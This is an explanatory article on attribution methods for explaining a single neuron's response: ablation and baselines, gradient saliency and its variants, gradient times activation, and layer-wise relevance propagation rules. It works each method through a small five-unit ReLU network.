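# Relevance and information-flow measures for finding the network pathways behind a neuron's response

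## What it means to explain one neuron's response

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives from the layer before it. Attribution is the attempt to identify which earlier units, and which chains of connections between them, produced one neuron's activation for one input. Every weight and intermediate value of a trained network can be inspected, but a single activation can depend on thousands of earlier units, some raising it and others lowering it, and a list of their values does not show which of them mattered.

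Since about 2010, researchers have proposed several families of measures for scoring the units and connections behind a neuron's response. Some use the gradient of the response, and others pass the response backwards through the layers under fixed rules. Still others are based on pruning, information theory, or deleting units and running the network again. The measures can disagree even on a network of five units.

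The target neuron is the neuron under study. It may be an output, such as the score for "dog" in an image classifier, or a neuron in the middle of the network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a single real-valued output because that output could itself be a hidden neuron in a larger network. The layers after a hidden neuron play no part in producing its activation.

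### Three questions about one neuron

Someone who asks what a neuron "does" may want to know what it responds to in general, which neuroscientists call its receptive field. The usual method is to search a dataset for the inputs that activate the neuron most, or to synthesise an image that does so. Khakzar and colleagues call this feature visualisation and treat it as separate from attribution, which concerns what mattered in one particular input. The two can easily give different answers. For example, a neuron that responds to both curved edges and red patches may owe its activation on a given photograph to the curve alone.

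Attribution measures address the question of what drove a neuron on a particular input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives a strict version of this question for small pieces of weight matrices. It defines a piece as causally important on an input if the model needs it to compute the output, and unimportant if one can remove any amount of it without changing the output. The same piece may therefore be important on some inputs and not on others.

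In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the set of neurons that matter varies between inputs. They scored the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of small language models, which had between 229,376 and 350,208 such neurons each, with the model's answer as the target. They did this for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and kept the top-scoring tenth of neurons for each example. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 percent of each example's set under one scoring method and 4.5 percent under another. Some of this variation may come from the scoring, since the two methods' sets for the same task barely overlapped. Even so, a list of the neurons that matter for a task is a poor guide to which neurons mattered on one example of it.

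A third kind of explanation describes what the neuron does to the network's output, its projective field. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out that in the image classifiers they study, a hidden unit's activation cannot be negative, but its effect on the output can be. Activation alone therefore does not show whether a highly active unit raises or lowers the output.

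*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a description of what activates a unit also describes its effect. One example is a feature (a learned direction in a language model's activations) that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance. When the researchers amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. The feature's inputs and outputs together suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Across four language models, the researchers wrote some descriptions from the texts that activated a feature most and others from the words it promoted. They tested how well each description predicted what activates the feature, and how well it identified text the model generated with the feature amplified. Descriptions from activating texts generally did better on the first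 test and worse on the second, often by wide margins.

For this reason, researchers now label features using several kinds of evidence. The prompt template in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the labelling model the text being analysed, excerpts on which the feature was strongly active, and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. The text being analysed shows where the feature was active, but not which earlier units activated it.

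The tools for the second and third questions are the same. To find a neuron's effect on the output, one takes the output as the target and scores the neuron as one of the upstream units.

### A network of five units

In a standard feed-forward network, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and small changes in its inputs have no effect through it on later neurons.

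A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one target is large enough to show most of the difficulties:

- inputs: x1 = 1 and x2 = 2
- first hidden unit: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- second hidden unit: h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1) = 1
- target: t = ReLU(2·h1 − 3·h2) = ReLU(6 − 3) = 3

The unit h1 adds the two inputs. The unit h2 does not depend on x1 and has a bias of −1, so it is inactive unless x2 exceeds 1. The target receives h1 with a weight of 2, which excites it, and h2 with a weight of −3, which inhibits it. The task is to explain how the network produced t = 3.

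A path is one chain of connected units, one per layer, from an input to the target neuron. This network has three: x1 → h1 → t, x2 → h1 → t and x2 → h2 → t. A pathway is a union of paths, which forms a subnetwork leading to the target. Khakzar and colleagues use "pathway" in this sense, but usage varies. In *NPC* (2022), a "critical decision path" is a sequence of sets of neurons, one set per layer, which is a pathway as defined here. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) counts any connected set of hidden units as a path, even if two of them are in the same layer.

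### Why one cannot list the paths

A path through a fully connected network passes through one unit in every layer, so the number of paths is the product of the layer widths, which is usually too large for each path to be examined in turn. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives the count for the hidden layers as n₁ × n₂ × … × n₍L₋₁₎. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) includes the inputs and gives d·wᵏ for d inputs and k hidden layers of w units each.

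In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) work with a network that takes 784-pixel images as input and has 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons. The network is tiny by current standards, with 1,536 hidden neurons and about 280,000 connections, but it has 784 × 128¹², or about 1.5 × 10²⁸, paths to a single output. A computer checking a billion paths per second would need almost 500 billion years to check them all.

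The ReLU removes some of these paths. *GLAI* (2025) defines a path as active for a given input only if every hidden neuron on it is active, so one inactive neuron blocks the whole path. While the same neurons stay active, the network is a linear function of its input, and a neuron's value is a sum over the active paths that end at it, plus terms from the biases. Even if half the neurons in every layer of the 12-layer network were inactive, almost 4 × 10²⁴ active paths would remain.

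Most methods get around the problem with the chain rule of calculus. The derivative of t with respect to x2 is the rate at which t changes when x2 changes very slightly. Since x2 feeds two hidden units, its derivative has two terms:

∂t/∂x2 = (∂t/∂h1)·(∂h1/∂x2) + (∂t/∂h2)·(∂h2/∂x2)

The derivative of an output with respect to any earlier unit is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the local derivatives along it (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023, *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*). The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, explain that when a computation uses a quantity several times, one adds up its effects through each quantity computed directly from it.

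That sum has one term for each path. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the total without listing every term. It starts at the target and works back one layer at a time, so it computes ∂t/∂h1 once and reuses it for every path that reaches h1. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of connections (about 280,000 in the network above) instead of the number of paths (about 10²⁸). However, backpropagation gives only a single total per unit. Du and colleagues note that this total doesn't show how it is made up, for instance whether a few paths dominate the rest. Most measures that score units involve the same trade-off, and only a small group of methods scores whole paths.

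### Ablation and the choice of baseline

The most direct way to find out whether a unit mattered is to remove it. Ablation sets a unit to a fixed value, often zero, and reruns the rest of the network. Khakzar and colleagues call the resulting change in the response the unit's marginal contribution. The results for the five-unit network are as follows.

| Set to 0 | h1 | h2 | t | Change in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
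| nothing | 3 | 1 | 3 | |
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| h2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | +3 |

These values are exact, so they are a useful standard for judging scores obtained in other ways. However, they need not add up to the response. The values for the two inputs do, since 2 + 1 = 3. But removing h1 lowers t by 3 and removing h2 raises it by 3, so the values for the hidden units sum to 0, although t is 3. This happens because the effect of removing each hidden unit depends on the other. If h2 is already at zero, removing h1 lowers t from 6 to 0. If h2 is still active, removing h1 lowers t by only 3, because the target's ReLU keeps t from going below zero. Once h1 is removed, removing h2 doesn't change t.

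Ablation also requires choosing a baseline, the reference input or activation that stands for a missing signal. In the example, the baseline is the input (0, 0), at which h1, h2 and t are all 0. Setting a hidden unit to zero therefore gives it its baseline value, which is convenient but does not hold in general. Khakzar and colleagues defend using zero for ReLU networks, arguing that a positive activation indicates that a feature is present in the input and a zero indicates that it is missing.

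A different replacement value can reverse the conclusion. Setting x2 to 1 gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and t = 4, so the response rises by 1, whereas setting x2 to 0 lowered it by 1. Both results are correct, because x2 = 2 raises the response relative to an absent input and lowers it relative to a weaker input of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore treat each choice of baseline as a different question about the network.

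In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, zero has no special meaning as a unit's value. Researchers commonly replace the value with zero, the unit's mean over many inputs, or a value taken from another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the first two by splitting the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head whose output is nearly the same on every input can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. A review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), adds that zeros may cause disruptions that never occur in normal operation.

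How much the replacement value matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that its method had selected and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros, and in 3 percent when they were values from other inputs. When the experiment replaced only the selected components, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven points. Li and Subramani also removed the units they had selected, and they reached the same conclusions with means as with zeros. This difference between experiments makes sense, because replacing nearly the whole network disturbs it far more than replacing a small part.

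### Cancellation

The input x2 excites the target through h1 and inhibits it through h2. Setting x2 to zero lowers h1 from 3 to 1, which subtracts 4 from the target's weighted sum, and lowers h2 from 1 to 0, which adds 3. The net effect is the fall of 1 shown in the table. By that figure x2 matters half as much as x1, yet x2 is the larger input and the only one that acts on both hidden units. This effect is called cancellation, where positive and negative paths through the same unit offset each other and make its net score small.

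The effects of x2 through the two hidden units can cancel completely. If the weight from h2 to the target were −4 instead of −3, t would be 2 whether x2 was left in place or set to zero. Ablation would then give x2 a score of 0, even though x2 still drives both hidden units.

Liu and colleagues give the example of the retina, which enhances edges because inhibition through parallel pathways cancels the excitation in uniform regions. They argue from such cases that excitation and inhibition are properties of paths, not units. This holds for x2 and any other unit whose signal splits and later recombines, but it is too strong for a unit like h2, which reaches the target by a single connection and can only inhibit it.

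Melander and colleagues found related opposing effects in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They scored each channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image) and added up its positive and negative contributions separately. In the early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals too. This tendency weakened in deeper layers. A small net score for an early channel is therefore weak evidence that the channel did little.

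## Gradient saliency, from 2010: why sensitivity is not contribution

The simplest attribution measure scores each unit by the derivative of the response with respect to that unit, which backpropagation computes in one backward pass. This derivative measures sensitivity, or how the response changes when the unit's activation changes very slightly. It can differ, even in sign, from the unit's contribution, which is its share of the actual response.

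In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal publication 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using gradients to explain a single decision by any classifier. If p(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to a class, the explanation at the data point x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), which has one entry for each input feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much.

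One test of gradient saliency used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. The substructures were ranked by their average gradient across 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also reflected a known exception. Epoxide groups usually make a molecule mutagenic, but not in steroids, and the epoxide gradient was slightly below zero in almost all steroids that contained the group.

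A chemist deciding how to modify a compound needs this kind of information. But chemists can only add whole epoxide groups, and the gradient predicts the effect of adding one only if the model's output keeps changing at roughly the same rate as the input goes from no group to a whole one.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Near a given image, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixel values, and the gradient gives the slope for each value. The pixels with the largest slopes need to change least to affect the score most. The paper's saliency maps show the absolute value of each pixel's slope or, for colour images, the largest of its three absolute values.

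They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. They had trained the network only on image labels, not object positions, and their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. This result is evidence that the most sensitive pixels tend to lie on the object, but it does not measure how much each pixel contributed to the score.

### The gradient in the five-unit network

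At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, both hidden units and the target are active, so the derivatives are sums of products of weights:

- ∂t/∂x1 = 2 · 1 = 2
- ∂t/∂x2 = 2 · 1 + (−3) · 1 = −1

As long as the same units stay active, t = 2·x1 − x2 + 3, so the gradient exactly predicts how t changes with the inputs. For example, raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 lowers t from 3 to 2.9.

By this measure x2 is inhibitory, although removing it lowers t. As x2 increases from 0 to 1, h2 is inactive and t rises from 2 to 4. Then t falls, reaching 3 at x2 = 2, and the gradient reflects only this fall.

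Taking absolute values of the gradients, as Simonyan and colleagues did, would give 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which match the sizes of the ablation effects only by coincidence. At x2 = 3 the gradients would not change, but t would be 2 with or without x2.

Two variants, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. In the example, the signal reaching h2 is −3, so both methods drop it and x2 receives 2, the same score as x1. x2 would still receive 2 if the weight from h2 were −4, even though removing x2 would then have no effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that these methods can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively.

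### Saturation, thresholds and unstable gradients

Saturation occurs when a response has levelled off, so that small changes in the input no longer affect it. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, even though the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0. Ablating the inputs one at a time doesn't reveal their contribution either, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1.

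The five-unit network has a similar flat region where the target is inactive. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 6, the target's weighted sum is 14 − 15 = −1, so t = 0 and every gradient is zero. Setting x2 to zero would raise t to 2, so x2 keeps the target silent, but its gradient does not show this.

Baehrens and colleagues already discussed zero gradients as a limitation of their method. Where the probability is at its maximum, they suggested using second derivatives, which can identify the relevant feature but not the direction of its effect. They accepted that second derivatives also fail where the probability is flat over a whole region. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addressed the problem with a formal requirement: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Gradients fail this requirement, so the paper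 proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient between the baseline and the input.

Thresholds make the gradient a poor measure of contribution even where it is not zero. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 has a gradient of 0 while its input is below 10 and 1 when its input is above 10. In the five-unit network, h2 has such a threshold at x2 = 1, and setting x2 to zero crosses it. In a deep network, removing one input can switch many units on or off, and each switch may change the gradient.

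These switches can also make the gradient unstable between nearly identical inputs. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues tracked the gradient for one pixel while changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient fluctuated strongly. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients lose their structure as networks get deeper. In a standard 50-layer network they were indistinguishable from white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at a nearby one. When gradients are this unstable, even the direction of a neuron's effect on the output can change between similar inputs. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, preserved some of the structure at the same depth.

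Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and found little visible change beyond 50 samples. Across 200 images, the averaged maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients. But the researchers judged this by eye, and they allow that the original noisy maps may faithfully describe what the network does.

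Averaging replaces the sensitivity at one point with the average sensitivity around it, which is still not a contribution. In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to x2 puts about 16 percent of the samples below the threshold, where the gradient is 2. The average gradient is about −0.5, so x2 still appears inhibitory.

### Multiplying the gradient by the activation

In a linear model, each input contributes its value multiplied by its weight. Gradient times activation (or gradient times input, for the inputs) extends this to a network by replacing the weight with the gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, so the method has a baseline of zero even though the user never chooses one. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural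 Networks* (2017) treats the gradient alone as "local" attribution, which concerns very small changes, and the product as "global" attribution, which concerns a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

The table compares the estimate with the exact result of ablation.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Fall in t when the unit is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
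| x2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| h2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The estimate is exact for x1 and h2, because removing them does not switch any other unit on or off. For x2 it has the wrong sign, because it extends the falling line back to x2 = 0 and predicts t = 5, when the true value is 2. For h1 it is twice the true value, because the target's ReLU keeps t from going below zero.

The scores for the hidden units add up to 3, which is the response, but the scores for the inputs add up to 2 − 2 = 0. The missing 3 comes from the bias of h2. The derivative of t with respect to that bias is −3 and the bias is −1, so their product is 3, the constant in t = 2·x1 − x2 + 3.

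Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that this accounting is exact for every ReLU network. The output f equals the gradient times the input, plus the gradient with respect to each bias times that bias:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

They argue that each neuron's bias should therefore receive its own score. In the example, this score reflects how the bias weakens the inhibition from h2. Without the bias, h2 would be 2 and t would be 0.

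However, a score for a bias does not help someone who wants to know which input mattered. When the output has saturated, as in their example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a bias receives the whole response and the input none. Shrikumar and colleagues, by contrast, never assign scores to biases. They object that just above the threshold of the unit with a bias of −10, gradient times input jumps to about 10 for the input and −10 for the bias, although the unit's output is still close to zero.

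Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that this conflict has no general solution if each input gets only one score. They require the scores to depend only on the linear formula that applies around the input, as gradients do. They also require that one can recover the response from the scores and the input, which is a broader form of completeness. A linear formula with D inputs has D weights and one constant, and D scores cannot represent D + 1 numbers. In the example, two scores would have to represent 2, −1 and 3. A method must therefore give up one of the requirements or, like theirs, score something besides the inputs.

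The zero baseline also means that an input of zero always gets a score of zero, whatever its role. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black pixels have the value 0, no map made this way can highlight a black ball on a white background.

For hidden units in a real network, the estimate can be much better than in the small example. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) scored the filters of an image classifier on 100 images. For each image, it took the ten filters with the highest scores under a given measure, removed them one at a time, and compared each filter's score with the resulting fall in the class score. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for the paper's own measure, conductance, which is based on integrated gradients. It was only 0.07 for activation alone, so the most active filters are not necessarily those whose removal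 lowers the class score most.

The researchers caution that the test favours gradient times activation, since removing one filter is similar to computing a gradient with a large step. Each measure also selected its own ten filters, so the correlations were not computed on the same units. Still, the result suggests that removing one filter among thousands often changes too little for thresholds to matter much.

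### A comparison where the true sensitivities are known

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, chose a process simple enough that a network's gradients can be checked against it, which nobody can do with most networks. The process is the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that were originally a simplified model of convection in a fluid. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z, which trace out two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. A small change in the state usually has little effect on the near future when the state is on a lobe, but between the lobes it can determine which lobe the state enters next.

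The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then used the equations to calculate the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one. They applied seven methods to the network at 500 points and compared the results with three references: the true derivatives themselves, the derivatives times the state, and the derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline and multiplied by the distance from it.

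The methods fell into three groups, one around each reference. Plain gradients matched the true derivatives. Gradient times input grouped with relevance propagation, which passes the response itself backwards through the layers. Integrated gradients grouped with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the others. Scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the scores' signs raised the correlations to at most 0.35.

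Gradient and gradient times input differ most clearly between the lobes, where x and y are close to zero. The gradients for x and y are largest there because a small change in the state can alter its trajectory. Gradient times input gives both variables low scores there because it multiplies the large gradients by values near zero.

Each group's match with its own reference is partly built into the design, because each reference applies one method's formula to the true derivatives. The match shows that the network learned those derivatives reasonably well, but it doesn't show which formula gives the best explanation. The disagreement between groups is more informative because all seven methods were applied to the same network at the same points.

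The choice of baseline can bring the groups closer together. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values relative to nearby states instead of the average state, the pattern resembled that of the gradients. The same happens in the five-unit network, where the contribution of x2 relative to a baseline of x2 = 1 is −1, which equals its gradient times the distance from the baseline.

Sensitivity is therefore the right measure when the changes of interest are small. Weather forecasters need to know how small errors in today's measurements will affect tomorrow's forecast, and for decades they have calculated this by running derivatives backwards through physical models. The gradient of a neural forecasting model measures the same sensitivity. In work that Higgs and colleagues review, gradients from a neural model of cyclone Xynthia identified the same narrow band of moisture as a physical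 model. Another group used the gradients of GraphCast, a neural weather model, to correct its starting conditions, which reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86 percent.

A network's exact gradient can still misstate how the real system responds to a change. A third group found that GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold compared with a physical model. Accurate predictions do not rule out such errors. In the Lorenz-63 network, the scores agreed least with their references on the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities.

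## Relevance propagation, from 2015: passing the response backwards

Gradient times activation computes a unit's contribution indirectly, by multiplying the target's sensitivity to the unit by the unit's activation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead directly divides the target's activation among the units that feed the target, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the inputs. The amount a unit receives is its relevance.

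Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It shows which pixels count towards a class and which count against it. In one test, they trained a classifier to distinguish image tiles that contain a polygon from tiles that contain only circles or no shape, using labels that didn't give the shapes' positions. When they passed the classifier's score back to the pixels, those near polygons had positive relevance and those near circles had weakly negative relevance. The classifier was an older design based on local image features, not a neural network, but the method still applied because it only requires a computation that can be split into layers.

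### The basic rule

A unit i with activation aᵢ adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to the weighted sum of neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Including the bias bⱼ, the whole sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The backward pass has four steps:

1. Set the relevance of the target to its activation.
2. Give each input i of a neuron j a share of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ, in proportion to what it added to the sum: Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ.
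3. Add up the shares that unit i receives from all the neurons it feeds: Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next layer down, until the inputs have their relevance.

In the five-unit network, the target has a relevance of 3 and a weighted sum of 6 − 3 = 3, so h1 receives (6/3)·3 = 6 and h2 receives (−3/3)·3 = −3. The weighted sum of h1 is 1 + 2 = 3, where the 1 comes from x1 and the 2 from x2, so x1 receives (1/3)·6 = 2 and x2 receives (2/3)·6 = 4. The weighted sum of h2 is 2 − 1 = 1, where the 2 comes from x2 and the −1 from the bias. From h2, x2 therefore receives 2·(−3) = −6 and the bias receives (−1)·(−3) = 3.

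| Relevance passed down by | x1 | x2 | Bias of h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| h2 | 0 | −6 | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

### Conservation and the biases

In the table, the relevance in each layer adds up to the response of 3 if the bias is counted. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law. A neuron passes a total of Rⱼ·(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) to its inputs, so its bias can absorb relevance or add it. For h2 the factor is 1 + 1 = 2, so h2 has a relevance of −3 but passes −6 to x2.

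Bach and colleagues mention that one can also pass the bias's relevance back to the neuron's inputs. In the example, x2 is the only input of h2, so it would receive the extra 3 and end up with 1. The scores of 2 and 1 would then equal the drops in t from ablation. But if a neuron has several inputs, one has to choose how to divide the bias's relevance among them, because the network doesn't determine the split.

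In larger networks, the biases can receive most of the relevance. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) applied the basic rule to VGG-16, an image classifier, on 200 photographs. Relevance was conserved to within rounding error, but the biases received on average 92 percent of the class score. The pixels had large positive and negative relevances that mostly cancelled, so their total was only a small part of the score the method was supposed to explain.

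Conservation is also a weak requirement, because many ways of dividing the response satisfy it. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing the response in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the five-unit network, this would give h1 a relevance of 2 and h2 a relevance of 1. The total would be correct, but h2 would appear to excite the target. They therefore define relevance propagation as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and accept that rules satisfying those constraints can give different results.

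### When the basic rule equals gradient times activation

The basic rule gave exactly the same scores as gradient times activation, including the 3 for the bias. This is because an active ReLU neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ. Suppose that neuron j has a relevance of aⱼ·gⱼ, where gⱼ is the derivative of the response with respect to aⱼ. This holds for the target, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. The rule divides aⱼ·gⱼ by zⱼ, which leaves gⱼ, and multiplies this by aᵢ·wᵢⱼ. Summing over the active neurons j gives aᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·gⱼ, which by the chain rule is aᵢ times the derivative of the response with respect to aᵢ. Inactive neurons pass down neither relevance nor gradient.

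The equivalence therefore holds if each neuron's output divided by its weighted sum equals the slope of its nonlinear function. ReLU and linear neurons meet this condition, and Gibaru and Nyiri's proof also covers max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues used similar reasoning to describe several attribution rules as modified gradients.

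Many newer networks do not meet the condition. Some use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through and whose slope differs from the ratio of its output to its input. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with GELU neurons and normalisation layers, Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the basic rule's scores and gradient times input.

Where the equivalence holds, the relevance assigned by the basic rule jumps at thresholds, as gradient times activation does. With x1 = 1, the relevance of x2 drops from about 2 to about −1 as x2 passes 1, and the bias of h2 receives a relevance of 3, although t stays at about 4.

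### The ε, γ and αβ rules

The basic rule gives large scores of opposite sign whenever the positive and negative terms in a neuron's sum nearly cancel. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 4.9, the target's sum is 11.8 − 11.7 = 0.1, and the basic rule gives h1 and h2 relevances of 11.8 and −11.7 to explain a response of 0.1. Bach and colleagues' ε rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

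With ε = 1, the two relevances shrink to about 1.07 and −1.06 because the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance. A very large ε absorbs all of it.

The γ rule strengthens the positive weights instead. Writing w⁺ for max(0, w), and treating the bias like any other weight, it is:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ·(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖ aₖ·(wₖⱼ + γ·wₖⱼ⁺) + bⱼ + γ·bⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. If no activations are negative, the shares of inhibitory inputs shrink towards zero as γ grows.

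Bach and colleagues' αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions. Here zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of zᵢⱼ, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals for the neuron, including the bias:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Some papers write β with the opposite sign, so the condition becomes α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺ rule, which assigns no relevance to inhibitory contributions.

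Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the αβ rule conserves relevance only at neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions. The unit h1 receives only positive ones, so with α = 2 and β = 1 it would pass down twice its relevance. The relevance of the inputs and bias would then total 9, although the response is 3. To correct this, they drop the factor α when a neuron has no negative contributions, and the factor β when it has no positive ones, so that the remaining contributions share the neuron's relevance. The table includes this correction.

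| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Biases and stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.875 |
| γ = 0.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| γ = 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *Fall in t under ablation* | 3 | −3 | 2 | 1 | |

The relevance of x2 ranges from −2 to 2 across the rules, although every rule accounts for the whole response. Raising γ alone changes x2 from an apparent inhibitor to the more important input. At γ = 0.5, x1 has twice the score of x2, as under ablation, but without the ablation results there would be no reason to choose that value.

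Researchers also combine rules within one network. To explain how tissue images are classified, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected output layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. The resulting map depends on these choices as well as on the network.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and the positive-only rule

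A Taylor approximation offers a more principled way to choose a rule. It starts from a root point, an input x₀ at which the response is zero, and scores each input variable by multiplying the slope at x₀ by the variable's difference from its value at x₀. For a whole network, a suitable root point is hard to find. Bach and colleagues note that the nearest one may look identical to the original image, which would make the scores uninformative. Searching along the line towards an image of another class can lead far from realistic images.

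*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces this one difficult problem with many easy ones by making a separate Taylor decomposition for each neuron. For a ReLU neuron whose inputs cannot be negative and whose bias is zero or negative, the method finds a root point by keeping the inhibitory inputs at their actual values and reducing all the excitatory inputs by the same fraction, zⱼ/zⱼ⁺, which brings the weighted sum to zero. An excitatory input i accounts for (zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺)·zⱼ of the fall in the weighted sum. The inhibitory inputs don't change, so they account for none of it. These are the shares of the positive-only rule.

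In the example, the target's sum is 2·h1 − 3·h2, with h2 fixed at 1. The sum reaches zero when h1 falls from 3 to 1.5, so h1 receives the whole relevance of 3. The method then passes h1's relevance to the inputs by reducing x1 and x2 together until both are zero, which gives x1 relevance 1 and x2 relevance 2.

Passing relevance from one layer to the next also requires assuming that a hidden unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant. For h1 the constant is 1, since its relevance and activation are both 3. But t changes by 2 for each unit of change in h1. The decomposition is exact for each neuron separately, but the assumption used to combine these decompositions is only an approximation.

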